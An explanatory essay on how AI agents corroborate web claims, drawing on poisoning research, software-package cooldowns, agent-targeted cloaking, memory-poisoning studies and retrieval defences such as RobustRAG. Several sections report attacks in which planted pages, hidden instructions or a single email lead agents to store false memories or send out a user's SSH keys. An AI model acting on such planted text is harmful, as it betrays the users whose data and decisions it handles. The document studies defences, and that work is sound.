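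The gate also depends on a prediction. A tracker predicts that a moving object will be a little farther along in the next frame. An agent checking opening hours would naturally predict no change, but a price or a stock level can differ between two correct readings.

Genuine web content often changes. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) compared the images in a dataset from 2018 with what the same web addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were exact copies. The researchers searched for signs that an attacker had replaced images and found none. A gate that accepted only identical content would have rejected the other 1.8 million images.

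### One page fetched five times

Suppose the supplier's page lists the warehouse as closed on Saturday, and the agent fetches the page five times in a minute. All five copies match, so they satisfy even a 5-of-5 rule. If the page is wrong, the rule won't filter out the error, just as it won't filter out a false alarm that recurs in every frame.

Keeping a score would make the problem worse. With the earlier figures of 90 and 5 percent, each hit multiplies the estimated odds that a claim is true by 18, so five identical copies would multiply them by about 1.9 million.

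Fetching a page again can catch some errors that arise between the page and the agent's conclusion, but not errors in the page itself, which remain when it is fetched again. The page may have loaded only halfway the first time, for example, or the model may have misread a table. Errors like these can come and go much as radar noise does.

Repetition also costs the attacker almost nothing here, because the owner of a website pays about the same for the address and hosting whether an agent reads the page once or a thousand times.

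Carlini and colleagues estimated what this kind of control would cost. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses from which users must download the images. Some of the addresses were on domains whose registration had lapsed. The researchers calculated that for less than $60 a year, an attacker could buy enough of these domains to control at least 0.01 percent of the images in each dataset they studied. Several datasets now come with digital fingerprints of their images, so that downloaders can detect replacements.

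### True for a day, false for a year

Suppose a flood closes the warehouse one Saturday. The supplier posts a notice that morning and removes it when the building reopens the next day. An agent that reads the page once a day sees the notice once, so a 3-of-5 rule rejects it in favour of the usual hours. The notice matters on the one day it appears, whereas an object that is present on the road for only a tenth of a second is seldom something a car could hit.

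The opposite case is a false page that stays online for a year. Perhaps someone typed the wrong hours and nobody noticed, or an attacker built a page that looks like the supplier's. An agent could read it every day and collect 365 matching observations. The page may also have been right at first and become wrong when the warehouse changed its hours. Persistence then favours the outdated claim, because the correct one has only just appeared.

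A page's age is useful evidence only if someone would have noticed and corrected a mistake in that time. Let F(T) be the chance that someone finds and removes a false claim within time T. The share of false claims that outlast a wait of that length is

1 − F(T)

In a tracker, raising M removes more false alarms because random noise rarely repeats. For an AI agent, waiting longer removes more false claims only if somebody is checking them. Otherwise, F(T) remains zero and all the false claims remain.

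### Wikipedia's editors

Wikipedia is a favourable case, because its editors look for vandalism and often remove it within minutes. Carlini and colleagues studied how a false edit can still get into training data. Developers who train language models on Wikipedia use snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which came out twice a month at the time of the study. If a snapshot captures an article while a false edit is online, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

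The researchers estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could get false text into 6.5 percent of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia. They made no edits themselves, and expected Wikipedia's bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker below that figure.

The main proposal was for Wikipedia to hold each snapshot for a while before releasing it, and to apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Judging by how fast editors had reverted past edits, they would catch 90 percent of malicious edits in a one-day wait, compared with 50 percent in a five-minute wait.

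Those percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so F(T) for all false edits, including those nobody noticed, must be lower. Carlini and colleagues add that attackers could choose quiet articles or languages with few moderators. They also say that the wait depends on having a trusted person who can recognise a false edit, and they found no such person for web pages in general.

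### Malicious software and who catches it

More recent evidence comes from software packages, which are code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). An attacker who steals the publishing credentials for a popular package can release a malicious version under its name. Many development tools now offer a minimum release age setting, or cooldown, which makes them ignore any version published in the last few days.

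Cooldowns were first used to avoid broken software and excess update requests. According to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026), the update tool Renovate added one in 2019 because npm let authors withdraw a release within 72 hours, which could break software that had already adopted it. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) mentions another tool from the same year whose makers wanted fewer update requests. The tools that added cooldowns in 2025 and 2026 did so because of attacks.

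PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* give figures for how long malicious versions stayed available in recent attacks.

| Package or attack | Date | Time available | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx ("s1ngularity") | August 2025 | 4–5 hours | AWS |
| axios | March 2026 | 2–3 hours | AWS |
| LiteLLM | 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI |
| Telnyx | 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | PyPI |
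| Bitwarden CLI | April 2026 | 93 minutes | AWS |
| TanStack | May 2026 | 30 minutes | AWS |
| node-ipc | May 2026 | Less than 24 hours | AWS |

A one-day wait would have avoided all seven. Malicious releases can do a lot of damage within hours. Users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times, and the code stole passwords and other credentials as soon as it was on a machine. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour 19 minutes and took about as long again to block the files. Checking provenance, the record of where a release came from, would not have stopped every attack, because several of the malicious releases carried valid provenance records, according to AWS.

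Some attacks take longer to discover. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes the developer William Woodruff's analysis of ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. According to the passage quoted in *On dependency cooldowns* (2025), eight of the ten had a window of less than a week, and a 14-day wait would have prevented all but one. Tassio (2026) studied how long the malware listed in GitHub's advisory database took to detect and recommends an eight-day wait.

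Developers seem to pick a round number for the delay. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted GitHub's cooldown feature. When these projects set a general delay, they chose seven days in 64.3 percent of cases.

The detection times have the same weakness as the Wikipedia data, because an attack enters the list only after someone discovers it. They also depend on who discovers the attack. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson argues that developers who wait rely on others to get hacked first. He would prefer registries to hold back every new release for a few days while automated scanners and volunteers examine it. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already makes new packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing edition.

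According to Brockmeier, Woodruff replies that security companies do much of the checking and have a financial incentive to find malware quickly. If so, cooldowns could keep working even if most developers used them. *On dependency cooldowns* doubts that anyone can predict this from attacks that happened when few people waited. The LiteLLM case doesn't settle the matter, because PyPI credits 13 reports from "concerned users" without saying how many of those users the malware had already affected.

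On either account, people find malicious packages quickly because popular software gets a lot of attention. Few people would check a new page about a warehouse's opening hours, so an agent that waited a week before trusting it would learn only that the page was still there.

A package's age is also easier to establish than a web page's. Each release has a version number and an upload date, while a web page's text can change at the same address, so an agent may find text posted this morning at an address that has existed for ten years.

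Paterson also applies his argument to the files of written instructions that AI agents can download to learn new tasks, which he compares to software packages. For his own public collection of such files, he favours two reviews before release, one by moderators and one by the owner of the agent that wrote the file. He thinks it is hopeless to tell language models to be careful with recent uploads.

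### Pages that only agents see

People can report a false page only if they see it, and some websites show AI agents something different from what they show people. This is a form of cloaking, in which a site changes its content depending on the visitor. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how malicious sites have long shown a harmless page to search engines and security scanners and a harmful one to human targets. The paper focuses on the reverse, where only AI agents receive the harmful page.

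*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measured how often sites treat agents differently. Agents from large AI companies usually identify themselves when they request a page, and OpenAI's, for example, uses the name ChatGPT-User. The researchers requested pages from 4,705 popular sites under names like this one and, within a minute or two, as an ordinary Chrome browser.

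They fetched each page three times as Chrome to learn how much it changed by itself, because advertisements and headlines rotate. In a simple comparison, two Chrome fetches differed on 7.2 percent of sites.

When the researchers used the name ChatGPT-User, 74 percent of sites sent them the same page as the browser, 21 percent refused the request and 5 percent sent an altered page. Most of the alterations were not specific to AI, since 2.9 percent of sites altered the page for a made-up bot. Only four sites served text that was addressed to AI systems and withheld from browsers. One of them, a major news publisher, showed sponsored text for a bank to every AI agent but not to human readers or Google's search crawler.

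Fetching these pages again would have revealed very little. When the researchers returned four to five days later, 98.6 percent of the refusals and 90 percent of the alterations recurred. Sites were reacting to the agent's name, so an agent that gave the same name got the same treatment. The deliberate differences persisted, unlike the rotating headlines. The researchers found these differences by comparing two kinds of visitor at nearly the same moment, which tests corroboration rather than persistence.

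The study probably overstates how often sites turn real agents away, because the researchers imitated the agents only by name. Anthropic's own fetcher, which sends requests from addresses that sites can verify, received 77 percent of the pages that sites had refused to the imitation. The researchers could not imitate those addresses, so they may also have missed sites that show false pages only to verified agents. Whether a site refuses an agent or shows it a false page, the user sees only the agent's answer and has no reason to report anything.

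### What waiting costs

Even where someone is checking, the protection has to be worth the delay. Let q be the chance that a claim is false, and L the loss from acting on it if it is. Waiting for time T makes sense if its cost, C(T), is less than the loss it prevents on average:

C(T) < q · F(T) · L

Suppose 5 percent of claims are false, acting on a false one costs $200, and waiting a day exposes 90 percent of the false ones. Waiting is worth up to $9 per claim (0.05 × 0.90 × $200). If nobody is checking the claims, waiting exposes none of the false ones, so any delay that costs money is a waste, however serious the wrong action would be.

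Agents often have more time than cars do. An agent booking a delivery for next month may lose nothing by waiting overnight, but a user deciding whether to drive to the warehouse now can't use an answer that arrives tomorrow.

Waiting does the most harm when the new information is a correction. AWS describes a trade-off between new software releases, which may contain malware, and old ones, which may contain flaws that attackers know about. PyPI therefore advises pairing a cooldown with a way to install security fixes sooner, and notes that Renovate and GitHub's Dependabot let such fixes skip the wait by default. Similarly, the Munich research car can brake without waiting when an object is already close.

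Attackers can try to exploit an exception. In the discussion below Brockmeier's article, one reader pointed out that if a package's maintainer can trigger an immediate update, a malicious maintainer can too. Another suggested that attackers might avoid labelling a release as a security fix, because the label attracts attention. Anyone who can publish a false closure notice can also mark it urgent, and on an obscure web page that label would attract less attention.

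### False claims in an agent's memory

Once an agent has stored a false claim in its memory, the attacker no longer needs to keep the page online. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes how this can happen without a break-in: corrupted text arrives through a tool, and the agent saves it as part of its normal work. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes the process with two formulas:

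M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Here τ_t is the full record of session t, including tool results. After the session, the update operation U turns the old memory into the new memory, M_t. When a session begins, the retrieval operation ρ selects entries relevant to the user's request, x_t, and passes them to the model as c_t. A false result that enters τ in one session can therefore reappear in any later one. It can keep returning even though the benchmark's attacker does not alter later tool results.

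A tracker limits this problem by deleting tracks that stop receiving detections. The camera tracker that Jia and colleagues studied deletes them after 2 seconds. A memory entry can last much longer, and retrieving it can look like another observation even though nobody has checked the warehouse again. A car's memory for signs is the closest parallel on the road, since the attacker also has to succeed only once. If each of 20 hostile pages has an independent 10 percent chance of getting a claim into memory, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 percent.

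Experiments from 2026 suggest that agents readily store hostile text. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of attack on two agents and reported an average success rate of about 50 percent. Agents that read and wrote memory more aggressively were easier to attack. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) used documents and web pages to plant false memories about the user, which could stay dormant for several conversations before affecting one. Assistants stored these memories in up to 99.8 percent of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95 percent with Kimi-K2.6. A stored memory does harm only if the assistant later retrieves and uses it.

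Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, measured how long planted text lasts. They exposed agents to hostile web pages and then gave them 20 rounds of unrelated tasks. In the agents whose memory held only recent text, new text displaced ordinary injected instructions, but an attack designed to persist was still there in every round because the agent itself kept renewing it.

The attack succeeded in about 77 percent of cases when agents stored their history word for word, but in 15 percent or less when they stored reflections or condensed lessons.

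Companies have begun to use the same weakness for marketing. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that carry hidden instructions for the visitor's AI assistant. When someone clicks the button, the instructions also try to make the assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first in future.

All of these attacks except some in the broader surveys involve instructions, but an attacker doesn't need them. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) used a benchmark that hides the answer to each question in roughly 50 past chat sessions. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short exchanges that repeated a wrong answer, for example that the user has 15 Spotify playlists when the correct number is 20. These exchanges made up 1.2 percent of the stored memories and cut the agent's accuracy from 85 to 30 percent. A filter that caught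 83 percent of indirect prompt injections in a separate test stopped none of the 360 exchanges, because a wrong number like 15 doesn't look suspicious.

The agent retrieved the 15 best-matching memories for each question. On average, three of them were false, and a false one always ranked first. A rule that required three matching entries could have accepted the wrong number of playlists, since one attacker had supplied all three and could add another observation by writing a few more words. The correct number might have come up in only one conversation.

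Karunanidhi also tested a ranking that favours memories from trusted channels, such as the user's own messages, over those from web pages and tools. The ranking adds up several scores, including one for similarity to the question, with weight w_s, and one for trust, with weight w_t. If the other scores are equal, a memory from an untrusted channel still ranks above a trusted one when its lead in similarity is greater than

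0.7 · w_t / w_s

where 0.7 is the gap between the two trust scores. With the system's default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, the required lead was 0.175. The false statements resembled the questions so closely that they had a lead of 0.32, and the ranking made almost no difference. With weights of 0.35 and 0.45, the required lead rose to 0.544 and accuracy recovered from 30 to 47.5 percent.

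The stricter setting also kept the agent from retrieving true information. In another test, there was no attacker, and the correct answers had arrived through an untrusted channel. Accuracy fell from 86 percent without the ranking to 4 percent with it, because the agent retrieved no memories that contained an answer. The supplier's own web page would count as an untrusted channel, even though it may be the best source for the warehouse's hours.

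## Counting agreement across retrieved documents

An agent that retrieves ten documents at once gets ten observations without waiting. It could count how many of them support each answer and ignore any answer with too little support, much as a tracker ignores an object with too few detections. A car's association gate matches detections by comparing their positions. Text has no positions to compare, so the agent's software has to recognise when two differently worded documents give the same answer.

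The closest published equivalent of M-of-N confirmation for language models is RobustRAG. Xiang, Wu and colleagues designed it for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from retrieved passages (*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, 2024).

### A 2-of-10 rule for text

An ordinary retrieval system puts all the passages into one context. RobustRAG splits them into groups and prompts the model with the same question once per group, with only that group's text in the context. In the standard setting each group is a single passage, so ten passages produce ten separate answers. RobustRAG discards any "I don't know" answers.

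It can't simply count identical answers, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would then count as different. Instead, it extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. An attacker therefore gains nothing by repeating a word many times in one passage. RobustRAG keeps every keyword whose count is at least

μ = min(α · n, β)

where n is the number of answers left after discarding the "I don't know" responses. For short answers, α is 0.2 and β is 3. With ten answers the threshold is 2, which makes this a 2-of-10 rule. The model then receives the question and the surviving keywords in alphabetical order, without any of the passages, and writes the final answer.

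The threshold falls when fewer passages contain an answer, because a fixed threshold might remove every keyword. When five passages contain an answer, the threshold is only 1, so a single planted passage can add its own keyword to the list. The model then has to choose between that keyword and the keywords from the genuine passages.

Keywords are a rough substitute for an association gate. "Sagarmatha", the Nepali name for Mount Everest, is a correct answer that shares no keyword with the English name. Matching keywords can also hide a difference in meaning. If several pages list a warehouse as open on Saturday and closed on Sunday, the surviving keywords could be "closed, open, Saturday, Sunday", which don't show which day it is closed.

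A second version of RobustRAG combines the passages while the model writes, instead of using keywords. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. RobustRAG calculates these probabilities separately for each passage, then adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. Suppose nine honest passages give "Everest" a total of 6.3 and "K2" a total of 1.8. A malicious passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, because no probability is greater than 1, so "Everest" stays ahead.

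For longer texts, the top token must also lead by a minimum margin. If it doesn't, RobustRAG uses the token the model would have generated without any documents. An attacker who plants documents can't influence that token, but it may be wrong if the model's training data doesn't cover the subject.

### What the certificate covers

Testing a defence against known attacks doesn't show how it would fare against stronger ones. Xiang and colleagues therefore calculate a certified guarantee, a lower bound on answer quality that holds against any attacker who can insert up to a given number of passages. The attacker may know everything about the system, write anything in those passages and place them anywhere in the search results.

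Take the question of the world's highest mountain, with ten passages and one attacker. The planted passage pushes out the lowest-ranked honest one, which leaves nine. Suppose six of the nine honest answers contain "Everest", two contain "K2" and one contains "Kilimanjaro". The threshold is 2, so each keyword falls into one of three groups:

- "Everest" and "K2" always survive, because the attacker can't remove votes from the honest passages.
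- "Kilimanjaro" has one vote, so the attacker decides whether it gets a second and survives.
- "Fuji" appears in no honest answer. The attacker can give it one vote at most, so it never survives.

However the attacker words the planted passage, the model can receive only one of two keyword lists, one with "Kilimanjaro" and one without. The researchers run the model on both. If it answers "Everest" both times, they certify the question. If the attacker controls more than 15 keywords, there are too many possible lists to check, so the researchers count the question as uncertified.

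The table shows results for Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, with ten passages, one of them malicious. The first two tasks use questions about recent news from the RealtimeQA dataset. RobustRAG used a simple majority vote for the multiple-choice questions and keywords for the rest.

| Task | Without an attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 81% | 71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 71% | 38% |
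| Natural Questions, short answers | 61% | 26% |
| Short biographies (score out of 100) | 64.8 | 46.6 |

An ordinary system answered 69 percent of the short-answer RealtimeQA questions correctly, and counting did not reduce accuracy on that task. However, the researchers could certify only 38 percent of the questions, 33 points below the counting system's accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, the gap was only 10 points. Matching is trivial when every answer is one of a few letters, and an attacker can't change the result if the winner leads by more votes than there are malicious passages. Multiple-choice questions are also easier in general, but the difference suggests that much of the guarantee is lost in matching free text.

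The remaining 62 percent of questions have no guarantee, but an attack on them may still fail. Xiang and colleagues tried attacks that plant false facts and attacks that plant instructions. Mistral-7B still answered 72 percent of the short RealtimeQA questions correctly. Across the tests, the defence cut attack success from 90 percent or more in the worst cases to about 10 percent. With the older Llama-2-7B, for example, planted instructions succeeded 97 percent of the time without RobustRAG and 12 percent with it.

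The guarantee holds only if useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. Honest passages that don't answer the question don't count, so an attacker may need far fewer than half of the passages. If only two of ten passages contain the answer, two planted passages are enough to remove any guarantee. When the researchers let the attacker control five of ten passages, certified accuracy fell to zero.

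An agent also can't use the certificate to decide whether to trust a particular answer, because calculating it requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be honest. Researchers have these for a test set, but an agent doesn't have them for a new question.

### Why the passages have to stay apart

A radar echo can affect how the tracker interprets other echoes only through its position, but when a model reads ten passages in one context, the text of one can change how it interprets the other nine. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack in which one planted document leads the model to treat the correct answer as outdated. Adding genuine documents that give the correct answer doesn't necessarily help, since the model may treat all of them as outdated.

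A shared context offers some protection against weaker attacks. Wang, Jia and Gong (2025) note in *ObliInjection* that some earlier attacks on retrieval systems worked well only when the planted passages formed a majority. Two other attacks succeeded in 7.0 and 0.2 percent of cases against Llama-4-17B when the attacker controlled one of 100 product reviews.

Their own attack removed most of that protection. It succeeded close to 100 percent of the time in most settings, although the attacker controlled only one of the 6 to 100 pieces of text in the context and didn't need to know its position. The tests covered three datasets and twelve models. The attack also worked on models it had not been designed for, including GPT-4o. In the review example, one hostile review could make the model's summary call the product useless despite 99 honest reviews.

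Such an attack is possible only if the software retrieves the hostile text. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that software never retrieved unadapted hostile text in response to ordinary questions, even from small collections. Once they adapted the text for retrieval, the software retrieved it nearly every time across 11 collections, some with millions of documents. Adapting it cost as little as $0.21 per targeted question.

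They then tested a complete system of several GPT-4o agents working together. The user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic, and many genuine emails were relevant. In over 80 percent of trials, one planted email led the system to run a program that sent out the user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers.

RobustRAG limits this kind of influence because the model never reads a planted passage together with a genuine one from another group. The planted passage may completely control its own group's answer, but that answer still counts only once toward each keyword.

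Larger groups weaken this protection. If RobustRAG puts three passages in each group, ten passages make only four groups, and one malicious passage can corrupt one of the four answers. But the model has more information for each answer. With Mistral-7B and the version that adds probabilities, groups of three eliminated a 7-point loss of accuracy on RealtimeQA, but RobustRAG could certify fewer questions.

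### Matching by contradiction

Three of RobustRAG's designers also worked on *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), which criticises RobustRAG's keyword matching for losing information. The newer method also gets a separate answer from each document, but instead of looking for shared words, it uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. The software then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the language model reads those documents together to write the final answer. If two sets are equally large, the software picks the one with higher-ranked search results, on the assumption that high positions are harder for an attacker to obtain.

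This worked much better for longer texts. With Llama-3.2-3B, biographies scored 73 out of 100 without an attack, compared with 56 for RobustRAG and 72.6 for ordinary retrieval. When an attacker controlled the top search result, the score was 71, compared with 53 for RobustRAG.

Shen and colleagues prove that the chosen set is very likely to contain no malicious document if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the total number is large. The proof also requires a limit on how often the second model wrongly sees a contradiction between two honest answers. With eight honest documents, the limit is about 6 percent, and it gets stricter as the number of documents grows. The model they used is wrong about 9 percent of the time on standard tests of sentence pairs and about 30 percent of the time on deliberately difficult pairs. These error rates include other kinds of mistake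 and weren't measured on the isolated answers, so they can't show whether the model stays within the limit in practice. The proof also assumes that the model's errors are independent from pair to pair, but answers with similar wording may well confuse it in similar ways.

A planted claim also passes this test if no other retrieved document contradicts it. If only one document answers the question, that document becomes the whole set.

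### Matching by position in a space of meanings

Other methods give text something like a position. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts on similar subjects lie close together. In PRA-RAG, Tan and colleagues use embeddings to look for a majority among combinations of passages.

In the standard setting, the software retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 combinations of three. It computes an embedding for each combination, then finds the smallest ball centred on one of these embeddings that contains more than half of them. It averages the embeddings of the three passages in the central combination and gives the result to the model.

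The guarantee requires more than half of the combinations to be free of malicious text, which is stricter than requiring a majority of passages to be clean. One malicious passage among eight leaves 35 of the 56 combinations clean, but two malicious passages leave 20, which is too few. The method can still work when the condition isn't met. In a test with 20 passages, four of them malicious, 560 of the 1,140 combinations were clean, slightly less than half, and attacks succeeded at most 2 percent of the time.

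This table shows Tan and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B with one planted passage among eight. MS-MARCO contains ordinary search questions, while HotpotQA questions require information from more than one document.

| Method | MS-MARCO: correct | MS-MARCO: attack succeeds | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33% | 18% | 17% | 48% |
| RobustRAG | 66% | 12% | 56% | 24% |
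| PRA-RAG | 63% | 1% | 37% | 3% |

PRA-RAG nearly eliminated successful attacks, but on HotpotQA it gave neither the correct answer nor the attacker's in about 60 percent of cases. More attacks succeeded against RobustRAG, but it answered more questions correctly. The better choice depends on whether a wrong answer does more harm than no useful answer.

PRA-RAG's guarantee is also weaker than RobustRAG's. It limits how far an attacker can move the combined embedding, but doesn't show that the model's answer will be correct. For Mistral-7B and one attack, the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. At 90 degrees, two embeddings have no similarity by the measure PRA-RAG uses.

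The paper's main text presents the method as working even when clean and malicious passages lie very close together. But an appendix assumes a gap between clean combinations and those with malicious text, and explains that without one, no geometric method can guarantee a clean choice. A planted page may differ from the supplier's real one only by using "closed" instead of "open", and their embeddings could be very similar.

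Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, try to measure what a document claims and not just its topic. They feed the question to a separate model, first alone and then with each document, and record how each document changes the model's internal state. They subtract the part of the change that all the documents share, then keep the documents closest to the majority, up to half of the total. With one planted document among ten, attacks succeeded at most 11 percent of the time across three language models and three datasets.

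The researchers argue that a false claim leaves a trace in the model's internal state that rewording can't erase. But their proof assumes that true and false documents are far enough apart, and that fewer than half of the retrieved documents are malicious. In their tests, the defence broke down below that limit. When four of the ten documents were planted, the attacker's answer was already more common than the correct one.

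### When agreement looks like an attack

These methods treat agreement as a sign of truth, but an attacker who plants several documents will usually make them agree. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes a defence against this that removes near-duplicates, groups the remaining documents by meaning and discards groups whose structure looks suspicious. The paper acknowledges that the defence may discard honest documents that closely agree, because they can look like a coordinated attack. The defence may also miss an attack with only a few planted documents, because their pattern is too faint.

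GuardRAG and RobustRAG could therefore treat the same evidence in opposite ways. If four documents give nearly identical accounts of a warehouse's opening hours, RobustRAG counts four votes, while GuardRAG may treat their similarity as a sign of a coordinated attack. The text alone may not show which is right, since honest sites also copy from each other.

*ShieldRAG* (November 2026) compares several newer defences on questions where the attacker mixes different kinds of planted document. Existing defences generally became less accurate as the number of planted documents per question rose. The paper's own defence had the highest accuracy in all 15 mixed-attack settings.

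An agent can also look for more evidence instead of deciding from the documents it already has. *Socrates-RAG* (2026) tests this against coordinated copies of a false claim. Its system searches for evidence about the premises behind an answer, and declines to answer if it finds none. In 48 artificial test cases, this raised the share of safe, correct outcomes by 14.6 percentage points. The system did better than the comparison method in eight cases, worse in one and the same in 39, so the improvement comes from very few cases.

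### What a count leaves out

Some answers require combining documents. Suppose one page shows that a supplier ships from its Leeds warehouse, and another lists that warehouse's hours. A model that reads each page separately can't tell when the supplier ships, so it may answer "I don't know" both times. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage could answer. They suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each.

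Tests by other researchers give mixed results on how much this lowers accuracy. In Quan and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA without an attack, RobustRAG lowered accuracy from 73 to 57 percent with Mistral-7B, and by 16 to 21 points with two other models. Tan and colleagues found a drop from 55 to 44 percent with Vicuna-7B, but a slight rise with Mistral-7B. Tan and colleagues' ordinary system was much less accurate to begin with, so there was less accuracy to lose.

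Counting also works badly for facts that few documents contain. If nine pages list a warehouse's old hours and one lists the new ones, a threshold of 2 removes the correct answer. RobustRAG accepts an answer from a single page when the other passages contain none, because its threshold falls with the number of answers. But it would then also accept an answer from a single planted page. The opening hours of a small business may appear on only one or two pages, so correct pages may not outnumber planted ones.

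In other tasks, the documents aren't supposed to agree. A defect that one reviewer in a hundred reports may be the most useful fact in the reviews. When an agent chooses a software tool, its context contains a description of each tool, usually written by that tool's developer. Wang and colleagues list tool selection among the situations where one hostile text can take control. Ten honest descriptions of ten different tools don't confirm each other, so a vote among them would be meaningless.

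Actions are even harder to count. RobustRAG combines answers to one fixed question, but an agent takes several steps, and each result affects what it should do next. Separate readers might propose different actions that are all reasonable, such as phoning the warehouse or checking its website. Isolating the readers protects an agent only if they can't act. In the test with the planted email, a single reader with permission to run programs could have sent out the keys before any vote.

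*Cordon-MAS* (2026) raises a related objection to RobustRAG, that each isolated reader still works directly from text an attacker may have written. It proposes converting documents into structured claims before any agent can act on them. An agent would then receive an entry for the warehouse's Saturday hours instead of the full page. The entry could still be false, but it would leave much less room for an instruction.

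## Whether agreeing sources and tools are independent

Suppose ten websites list the same Saturday hours for a warehouse, but nine of them copied the hours from the tenth, which was wrong. An agent that counts websites, as RobustRAG counts passages, would count that one error ten times.

If two sources are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability p₁ · p₂. Suppose a reporter gets a certain fact wrong 5 percent of the time. Two reporters who research the fact separately are then both wrong 0.25 percent of the time, and ten are almost never all wrong. But ten copies of one reporter's article are all wrong 5 percent of the time, so they count as one observation.

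Most sources fall somewhere between these extremes. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent sources k partly dependent ones are worth:

k_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1) · ρ]

Here ρ is the average correlation between the sources' errors. Ten sources count as ten independent sources when ρ is 0, about two when ρ is 0.4, and one when ρ is 1.

### One memo read 32 times

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a formal definition of a report that adds nothing. The name comes from the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network pretends to be many. If Θ is the fact in question and R stands for the reports already received, a new report Z adds nothing when

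I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The left side measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already has R. It can be zero for a reworded copy, even if the copy shares no sentence with the original.

Bara also proves that the text of the reports can't always show whether they are independent. Suppose two reports agree, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If the second is a copy, the chance that they are right stays at 70 percent. If its author worked independently, the chance rises to 84.5 percent. The reports may read the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only their text has to be wrong in one case.

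In an experiment, a small language model repeatedly read a memo about a fictional company and estimated the company's revenue. Bara combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should contain the true revenue 95 percent of the time. With one estimate, the range contained it 94 percent of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, the range was far too narrow and contained it only 26 percent of the time. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, the range contained it 93 percent of the time.

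Rereading a memo can correct a reading error, but not an error in the memo itself. Even the reading errors had a correlation of about 0.72, because the same model did all the reading.

### Copied news

Copies are common in ordinary news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 for shared five-word sequences. The software linked 18.9 percent of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because these articles were only about 28 percent of the full collection and many copies were outside them. In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 52 came from the same news agency and 40 from newspapers with the same owner. Another 27 were false matches, caused by text such as login pages.

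AI search assistants cite such copies as if they were separate sources. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had passed an automatic correctness test. A third of them cited several web addresses that traced back to one original source.

Metales and colleagues then tested whether copies persuade language models. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge. They attributed the reports to invented news outlets. The table shows how often each model accepted a claim as true.

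| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies, labelled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% |

The two small models treated three identical copies as confirmation, even with a note explaining that all were reprints of one story. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet, so it seems to have responded to the number of outlet names. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including true ones, although it had accepted 64 percent of the false claims when it saw only one report of each. It apparently treated the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources. All four models are small or no longer current.

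Simple counting did worse in a simulation where each false claim had one original report and ten copies, as a network of copied websites might produce. Each true claim had one to three independent origins. A rule requiring three reports accepted every false claim but only a quarter of the true ones.

A second rule, which required two reports that the software had not linked as copies of each other, still accepted 57 percent of the false claims. The software detects 92 percent of lightly edited copies, so the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 percent. The rule counts each missed copy as a new source, and the attacker can raise this chance by publishing more copies.

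When three language models rewrote the articles, the software linked none of the 600 rewrites. Comparing names, numbers and quotations caught 91 percent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But this method recognised only 17 percent of the articles that journalists had based on a common source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

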